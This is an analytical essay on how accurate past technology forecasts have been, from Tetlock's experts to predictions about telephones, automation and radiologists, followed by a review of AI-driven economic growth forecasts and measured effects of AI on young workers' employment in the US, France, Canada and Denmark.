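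### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of how well experts predict politics and economics. He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on these subjects for a living, and collected about 28,000 predictions over almost twenty years. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how, for each question, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or getting stronger. Some accounts give the total as 82,361, probably because they count each outcome as a separate prediction.

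*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, did worse than chance. Those he called foxes, who used many sources and doubted themselves more, beat chance and sometimes beat the rule. Formal statistical models did better than all of them.

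Tetlock rejects the common summary of his study, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Random guessing is also an odd standard. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the questions offered only sensible options, so experts got no credit for knowing that an economy wouldn't grow by a million per cent. He thinks the simple rule is the fairer comparison, and the experts also did worse than the rule.

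Later tournaments were more encouraging. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) traces them to the American intelligence agencies' embarrassment over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. IARPA, the agencies' research arm, invited five teams to compete from 2011, and Tetlock's team planned to use 2,400 volunteers. Most of the questions closed within a year. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner reported that the best volunteers were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that some people can forecast specific events several months ahead, but it is not evidence that anyone can forecast a technology's effects on society 20 years ahead.

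Some things stay predictable for much longer. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked people which countries would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022. The scores measure how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to the countries that tested and declared nuclear weapons than to those that didn't, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists, even for 25-year forecasts. Changes to national borders were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 at only five years.

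These are impressive scores, but only a handful of countries acquired nuclear weapons in that time, and as Tetlock and colleagues admit, it was easy to rate Pakistan a greater risk than Ireland. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a chance of being right. World population also changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980. A forecast made that year, cited in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, put the population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only about 3% too high.

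### The telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compares early forecasts about the telephone with what happened. A history by Elon University lists many of these forecasts. People expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, draw people out of the cities, take business from the post office, help doctors, the police and criminals, reduce loneliness, and promote world peace. John Carty, an AT&T engineer, imagined a world telephone system that would join everyone on earth "into one brotherhood".

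Practical forecasts about the telephone were the most accurate. Doctors, police and fire services did come to depend on it. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and would later link cities. The network developed that way, though it helped that Bell was describing a business he wanted to build. Hopes that the telephone would defeat crime came mostly from journalists and reformers, not from the police or the people developing it. The forecast about cities was half right. Pool found that the telephone helped people move to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, because offices no longer needed messengers to carry every message between floors.

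Many people also expected the telephone to become a broadcasting service. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a Hungarian "telephone-newspaper", founded in 1893, which offered news, concerts and lectures and attracted more than 6,000 subscribers. The machine worked and customers paid for it, two tests that most forecasts fail. But radio later did the same job better. This is an example of Popper's problem, because a correct forecast in 1893 would have required foreseeing the invention of radio.

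Sceptics did badly too. In 1878 William Preece of the British Post Office thought Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. The price of the alternative was a sensible thing to consider, but he underestimated how useful a telephone becomes once other people have one. Bell's American network grew from nearly 600,000 telephones in 1900 to 5.8 million in 1910. (The most famous sceptical forecast, a Western Union report that called the telephone idea "idiotic", may be apocryphal. Collections of amusing mistakes are a poor substitute for studies like Wise's and Pool's.)

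### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The group argued that cybernation would produce almost unlimited goods with "progressively less human labor", and that the link between jobs and incomes was therefore breaking down. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

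Unemployment fell instead, from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of Americans with jobs rose by more than eight million. Machines replaced many workers, but tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War increased demand, and employers hired people to meet it. Productivity also grew much more slowly than the group expected. The group was wrong to predict total employment from the jobs that machines could take over.

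Congress set up a commission on automation later in 1964, which reported in February 1966. The commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It saw no sign that technology would advance too fast over the next decade for growing demand to offset the job losses, provided that the government adopted adequate policies. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families.

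This was a much better forecast. By 1976 about 16 million more Americans had jobs than in 1966. Unemployment was high again, at 7.7%, but that followed an oil shock and a deep recession, and productivity growth had slowed. The commission did not foresee the recession, and its condition of "adequate" policies was vague. Still, it had considered what would happen to demand, which the memorandum had not.

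### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those answers and used it to rate 702 occupations by features such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity each required. They counted an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of computerisation was above 70%.

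American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and nearly 160 million in 2025. Some of Frey and Osborne's individual ratings look accurate. They gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and the number of telemarketers has since fallen by more than half. But they also gave accountants 94% and heavy truck drivers 79%, and there are now more of both. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations commonly considered at risk and found no general acceleration in job losses.

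Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was a forecast of what technology would be able to do, but many readers treated it as a forecast of social effects. The two researchers wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs companies would actually automate, and the two decades it covers run until 2033, so it would be unfair to call the figure a failed forecast of unemployment.

The capability estimate was also fragile. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often do quite different things, and most have some tasks that are hard to automate. On that basis, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk, about a fifth of the earlier estimate. Such a large difference from one change in method suggests that neither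 number could support a precise forecast.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

The United States has more radiologists than it did then, and hospitals have struggled to find enough. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, which specialises in radiology, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023 and projected that the number would rise by about a quarter by 2055. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of about $520,000, 48% more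 than in 2015. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

Hinton was partly right about what AI could do. In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, AI support reduced the number of scan readings by 44% without missing more cancers. But many products detect only one or two conditions, and some work less well outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, according to a study that Mousa cites. Hinton's forecast therefore failed mainly because it generalized from one task to a whole profession, and also because demand for scans rose. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

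The forecast may also have affected its own outcome by discouraging students from entering radiology. In a 2019 survey of Canadian medical students by Gong and colleagues, one in six of those who would otherwise have put radiology first said they had ruled it out because they were worried about AI. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have had no newly trained radiologists from about 2021, in the middle of a shortage. AI could still reduce the number of radiologists later, but workforce planners needed the forecast to be right about the timing as well as the direction.

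### The Long Boom

In July 1997 *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom", in which the futurist Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden imagined 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world. They expected computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and clean energy to drive growth that could eventually double the world economy every twelve years. Their scenario also included people landing on Mars in 2020.

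The world economy doubled only about once in the 25 years after 1997. But some of the optimism of the time was justified, and a pessimist would probably have missed the gains that followed. The internet spread across the world, China and India grew quickly, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from almost 30% to under 10% by 2019, on the World Bank measure then in use.

Unusually, Schwartz and Leyden listed ten things that could stop their scenario from coming true. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how each one turned out.

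| Possible spoiler | What had happened by the early 2020s |
|---|---|
| A new cold war between the United States and China | Partly, with a trade war from 2018 |
| New technology fails to raise productivity | Partly, after a strong start |
| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | Yes |
| European integration stalls | Partly: the EU expanded, but Britain left |
| Climate change disrupts food supplies and causes famines | Not on the scale described |
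| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back | Partly, after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Pollution causes a surge in cancer | No |
| Energy prices soar | For a time, with oil above $140 a barrel in 2008 |
| A plague kills 200 million people | A pandemic, but with far fewer deaths |
| A cultural backlash stops progress | Partly, with a backlash against globalisation |

Schwartz and Leyden's list is remarkably good, although it leaves out a financial crisis like the one in 2008. It also shows why their main story, like any detailed scenario, was unlikely to come true as a whole. They gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell whether they were forecasting the boom or just hoping for it. Pool was more careful about this. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls Pool saying that if three outcomes had chances of 30%, 30% and 40%, he would predict the third and also predict that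 he would be wrong.

The Long Boom was wrong mostly about how technology would affect politics. Schwartz and Leyden expected new technology and open societies to strengthen each other, but several of the things that went wrong were government decisions that nobody could have predicted from trends in computing.

### Which forecasts have done better

The forecasts of social effects with the best record have been short-range, narrow, or conditional on a stated policy. The evidence is strongest for short-range forecasts, since Tetlock's studies and the later tournaments cover thousands of questions, but population and nuclear weapons were predictable decades ahead. Short-range forecasts are also easier because most things don't change much in a year. That may be why forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were still about right on employment.

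Narrow forecasts have fewer steps that can fail, but the evidence that they are more accurate comes mainly from individual cases. Bell's description of a telephone network held up much better than Carty's prediction of a brotherhood of man, and Hinton would have been more accurate if he had predicted only that AI would take over some of the reading of scans.

Conditional forecasts have the least evidence behind them. The automation commission's forecast was more accurate than "The Triple Revolution", but that is only one comparison, and a forecaster who is wrong can always say the condition wasn't met. "The Long Boom" was also conditional, on avoiding ten different disasters. A condition is useful when it names something that a government can choose and other people can check. For example, a forecaster could say that if Medicare continues to require a doctor to interpret every scan it pays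 for, the United States will have at least as many radiologists in 2029 as it has now. That could easily be wrong, but we would know by 2030. Amodei's predictions about particular diseases are narrower than most AI forecasts, but they are conditional on "everything goes right", which no government can choose as a policy.

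## Forecasts of economic growth from AI

Forecasts of economic growth are easier to check than forecasts of AI's other social effects. Statistical agencies regularly publish gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and they calculate it independently of AI forecasters.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a bet made in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep slump would not win the bet. At these stakes, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. They should want a somewhat higher chance, since the winnings would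 matter less to them in a country that had just become much richer.

GDP is an imperfect measure of how well people live. A free AI doctor that cured thousands of patients would add very little to GDP, because nobody would pay for the treatment.

### What counts as explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The table shows the effects of different growth rates if they lasted.

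| Growth per year | Time to double | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 times as large |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7 years | 4 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate that implies. They think most people who do this will end up with a much lower rate than if they had guessed it directly.

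People in the AI industry often predict double-digit growth. Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas treat this as a prediction of 100% a year, which seems ungenerous, since two doublings in a decade would require only 15% a year.

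### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known low one. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that when a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by a total of 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks affected, 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, 14.4%. The 4.6% combines a study suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another suggesting that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those. The 14.4% comes from experiments in which AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs, which are a little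 over half of all costs. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his corresponding estimate for GDP, an increase of 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

AI has improved a lot since those studies. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where companies often needed expensive custom systems. Recently, the price of reaching a given AI score has been falling 13-fold a year. By the end of 2025, people were already using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, more than the share Acemoglu estimated for the whole decade, but using AI for a task doesn't necessarily save 14.4% of its cost. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs. The last two rows are illustrations.

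| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% (every task that AI could affect) | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4 points |

The last result is more than 20 times Acemoglu's, so his number is probably too low by now. But even the higher figure would only bring American growth to between 3 and 4% a year. Other economists have already published estimates in this range, such as Aghion and Bunel's of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

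The formula can't produce explosive growth whatever the inputs, because it adds up one-time savings on a fixed list of tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu leaves out the most important effect, AI's potential to speed up research, and that even a modest change in how scientists work could double productivity growth. This is a good objection to treating 0.66% as an estimate of AI's whole effect on the economy. It matters less over Acemoglu's ten-year period, because discoveries usually take years to reach factories and hospitals.

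### Machines that can do all the work

The case for explosive growth assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments and identify three reasons why growth might then speed up tenfold. First, automating many tasks within a few years would itself raise output a lot. Second, companies could expand an AI workforce much faster than a human population grows. Third, AI workers would restore the old link between more output and more inventors. A country with twice as many workers, machines and researchers makes more than twice as much, because it also finds more new ideas.

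Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that the pair put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming that somebody develops AI able to replace human labour broadly.

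Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show how much depends on the share of production that machines account for. In one of their models, long-run growth is:

growth in output = growth in technology / (1 − machines' share of production)

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. The extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and so on. If machines account for a third of production, roughly as they do now, each round adds a third as much as the one before, and growth comes to 1.5% a year. If machines do all the work and natural resources account for the remaining 5% of production, each round adds 95% as much as the one before, and growth comes to 20% a year, even though technology still improves by only 1% a year.

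This is a strong result, but it requires machines that can do everything, including building, installing and repairing other machines. Automating research alone would do much less. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r, the returns to research, is about one third for the whole economy, far below the 1 needed for progress to sustain itself. A temporary boom is still possible. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. An intelligence explosion in software could therefore happen without explosive growth in GDP, at least until AI had also taken over production.

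Epoch AI built its GATE model to bring economists and AI researchers closer together. The model links spending on AI to the share of tasks that AI can do, then to output, and then back to spending. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth surged more easily in the model than expected, and that the model supported much larger investments in AI. But the model has to assume how much computing power it takes to automate each share of the economy, which nobody knows. Trammell and Korinek also call some of the model's elements speculative.

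### Weak links and Baumol's effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needed as many players and as much time to perform a piece as in Beethoven's day, although musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. Work that machines can't speed up becomes relatively more expensive, so it takes up a growing share of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to AI, treating it as the latest stage of an automation process that has been going on for at least 200 years.

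Imagine an economy of 100 workers in which every unit of output needs one unit of computing work and one unit of care. At first each worker can do one unit of either in a year, so 50 people do each job and the economy produces 50 units. Then AI doubles the amount that each computing worker can do every year, while care takes as long as before.

| Year | Computing work per worker | Total output | Growth that year | Share of workers in care |
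|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 88.9 | 11% | 89% |
| 5 | 32 | 97.0 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Growth is explosive in the first year and has almost stopped by the tenth, although computing workers have become a thousand times as productive. Output can never reach 100 because there are only 100 people to provide care. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes a reviewer of Davidson's report who made the same point more generally. If productivity grows by 100% a year in one product and not at all in another, overall productivity growth eventually falls to zero. Another reviewer, Benjamin Jones, used farming as an example. Machines have taken over an enormous amount of farm work, and farms now account for only about 1% of American GDP.

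The example assumes that AI never learns to provide care. Suppose instead that, once computing work costs almost nothing, AI also takes over 10% of the remaining care tasks each year. The same 100 people can then concentrate on fewer tasks each year, and output grows by 11% a year. If AI takes over only 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2%, which could explain how two centuries of automation coincided with steady growth. The objection therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it means that the speed of growth depends on how quickly AI learns the hardest tasks, because progress on the tasks it already does well adds little.

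Charles Jones (2026), one of the economists who developed this argument, expects weak links to slow AI's effects without preventing them. He thinks AI is still likely to change the economy profoundly over a few decades. US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks the rate could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every task. Jones finished the article before joining Anthropic as a paid employee.

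### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic data would look like if a singularity were approaching, and whether they looked like that. Trammell and Korinek summarise his main results:

- Machines should be replacing workers easily enough that a shortage of workers no longer holds back output. They were not, and businesses still needed both.
- Growth should be speeding up, but it wasn't.
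- Computers and software should be a rapidly rising share of all capital, and they were not.
- Owners of capital should be receiving a rapidly rising share of income. Any increase was modest, and other causes could easily explain it.

One of the two has since extended the analysis to 2025 and found the same results. The supply chains for robots and computer equipment also showed little sign that machines were building more machines at an accelerating pace.

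These results are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by 2025. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, because economic statistics would give little warning of an explosion that starts in AI research. In the model with 20% growth, the data would also have looked normal until machines could do nearly all the work. But the absence of any signs so far counts against forecasts that AI will take over the economy gradually.

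### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of annual US economic growth, first without assuming a scenario and then under a "rapid" one. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks and at least as cheap and reliable, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts.

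| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2020s, rapid scenario | Late 2040s | Late 2040s, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even under that scenario, their median forecast was for slower growth in the late 2040s than America had between 1992 and 2001. The median economist gave a range of 1 to 7% for growth in the late 2040s, with a 10% chance of higher growth.

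This is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Korinek's mathematics. More than 15 years after such machines arrived, growth of 3.5% would mean that people still had to do a lot of essential work. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists the economists' reasons. Some are convincing, for example that businesses took decades to benefit from earlier technologies, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. Some economists argued that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth, which is a weaker reason because no country has ever had machines like these.

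The survey's final sample included only 69 economists, who were younger and less often cited than those invited, and the survey closed before AI solved its first Millennium problem. But the forecasters disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress on benchmarks would do little to bring their forecasts closer together. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two groups may disagree because of different starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

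Moll and Imas are more bullish than the surveyed economists. They accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and think 4 to 5% is a reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider double-digit growth extremely unlikely because it would need all of the following:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on the things that AI automates
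- buyers for the output, and companies willing to invest in producing it
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value
- explosive progress in technology because AI automates research

The list is useful, but it makes double-digit growth look harder to achieve than it is. In Trammell and Korinek's model, fully automating production leads to 20% growth even if technology improves by only 1% a year, so explosive research progress isn't necessary. The first two conditions are the most doubtful, and together they amount to the weak-links objection.

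Models that assume similar AI capabilities can also forecast very different growth rates. RAND, a research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can safely replace them entirely. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, much less than Trammell and Korinek's formula suggests.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths for the United States. By 2030, growth reaches 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that GDP in January 2030 would be $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI.

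Korinek and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they did ask American adults what they expected AI to do. When they put the median answers into their model, the results matched the substantial scenario. Yet members of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey, who forecast growth directly, predicted 2.4%. A forecaster's expectations about AI can therefore imply ordinary growth or a boom, depending on whether the forecaster or an economic model converts them into a growth rate.

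### Demand for what AI produces

The economist Diane Coyle objects in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that almost all of this research is about how much AI could help people produce, and very little is about what they would want the extra output for.

Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book, which he reissued because of the discussion of Moll and Imas's article, makes this argument more precisely. The argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and total spending stays the same. As prices fall, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that the share has stayed roughly constant.

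When prices fall fast, a small difference in elasticity has a large effect on spending. Suppose the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured. With an elasticity of 1.2, spending on AI rises by 67% a year and is 13 times as high after five years. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending falls by 40% a year, to a thirteenth of its original level after five years. In the first case, AI would soon dominate the economy. In the second, which Quiggin finds slightly more plausible, most of the money invested in data centres would be lost.

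The rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggests that demand has so far grown faster than prices have fallen. But AI has also become much better, so people may be paying for new abilities as well as responding to lower prices. In that case, their spending would slow down if the improvements did.

Automation could also weaken demand by changing who has money to spend. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would increase the share of output that goes to investment and shrink the share that consumers buy. Companies would then earn less from selling new AI products to consumers and have less reason to develop them. This could slow growth, though probably not immediately, since companies' purchases of machines from one another also count towards GDP. In Trammell and Korinek's models, machines that build more machines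 can drive rapid growth even if consumer goods still need human workers.

### Who receives the extra output

Workers could not tell from a correct GDP forecast whether they would be better off. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income is therefore almost exactly the same as without AI, about $20 trillion a year, and the additional GDP of about $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital.

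*AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) rightly emphasises an encouraging result of this calculation, that workers can receive a much smaller share without receiving less money in total. But unemployment in the scenario reaches 12%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job, so the same total goes to fewer people. Those who keep their jobs would earn more on average, while those who lose them would depend on savings, relatives or the government.

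Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall even if growth is explosive. If machines can do most things but people remain somewhat better at a few, wages could rise quickly, because each worker would have many machines to work with. If machines can replace people perfectly, wages could stop rising. If land and other natural resources also become scarce, wages could fall while output grows at 20% a year.

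## Measured effects on work, output and education

Forecasts of an economic boom and of mass unemployment both assume that AI does a large share of all work, but only about a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily.

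Figures for business AI use depend heavily on which businesses are counted and what counts as use. Genre and Parpais (2026), writing for France's central bank, found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of the year, including experimental use. Because the survey left out smaller firms and counted experiments, the result doesn't put France far ahead of the United States. If nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 1,000 employees does, only 10% of the businesses use AI, but that company employs 96% of the workers.

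The use of AI has grown much more slowly than its abilities. AI can now solve nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems, but few companies have problems like these. In the French survey, 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using AI more.

Improving an AI may also not save more time if people still have to check its work. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to process an invoice by hand, or seven to check one that an AI has processed. If the AI's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the clerk still spends seven minutes on each invoice, because nobody knows which ones are wrong. The company saves a lot of time only when it trusts the AI enough to stop checking most invoices, which may happen long after the AI is good enough, or never.

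### Jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. If both groups had started with 100 workers, the more exposed group would now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the other group's 110. News reports usually quote this 19% gap.

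Researchers have also looked for effects in France, Canada and Denmark. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent hiring. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study of hiring and job separations (people leaving or losing jobs). In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours.

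| Country and data | Comparison | Main result | Main difficulty in attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: payroll records to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds 19% below that of less exposed peers | Exposed occupations differ in other ways, such as education |
| France: hiring records to March 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds down 28% in the most exposed and 7.5% in the least | Fewer people are leaving these jobs too |
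| Canada: labour force surveys to August 2026 | Hiring and separations before ChatGPT and now, by exposure | No broad evidence of an AI effect | Tariffs, immigration and the pandemic affected hiring at the same time |
| Denmark: surveys and official records to December 2024 | Users and non-users, before and after | No effect on pay or hours larger than 2% | Users chose to use AI, and the data are two years old |

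Some features of the American data do suggest that AI is a cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work.

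Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. It's hard to know which figure is better. The pandemic may have harmed young graduates in ways unrelated to AI, but AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect.

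ADP's clients differ from typical American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 in a large Census survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic. Of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020 relative to the least exposed, about 13 reversed those early gains and the other 17 were a further decline.

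Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive. They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would equal only about 1% of the jobs in the sample.

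The French results are similar, but they show more clearly how hiring can fall without much change in employment. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, employers in the most exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts. But the number of young people whose permanent contracts ended also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. With these changes, an occupation with 1,000 young workers that used to lose and hire 200 a year would lose 154 and hire 144. It would shrink by only 1% a year, but people looking for their first job would have 56 fewer openings.

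Part of the fall in French hiring probably happened because fewer workers left their jobs and needed replacing. AI could also have reduced departures by making workers nervous about changing jobs, but a weak economy would have much the same effect. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Canada's figures show the opposite pattern. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% before ChatGPT to 3.3% in 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main reason young Canadians couldn't find work, the second group should have had the larger fall. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks firms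 may have hired too many people then.

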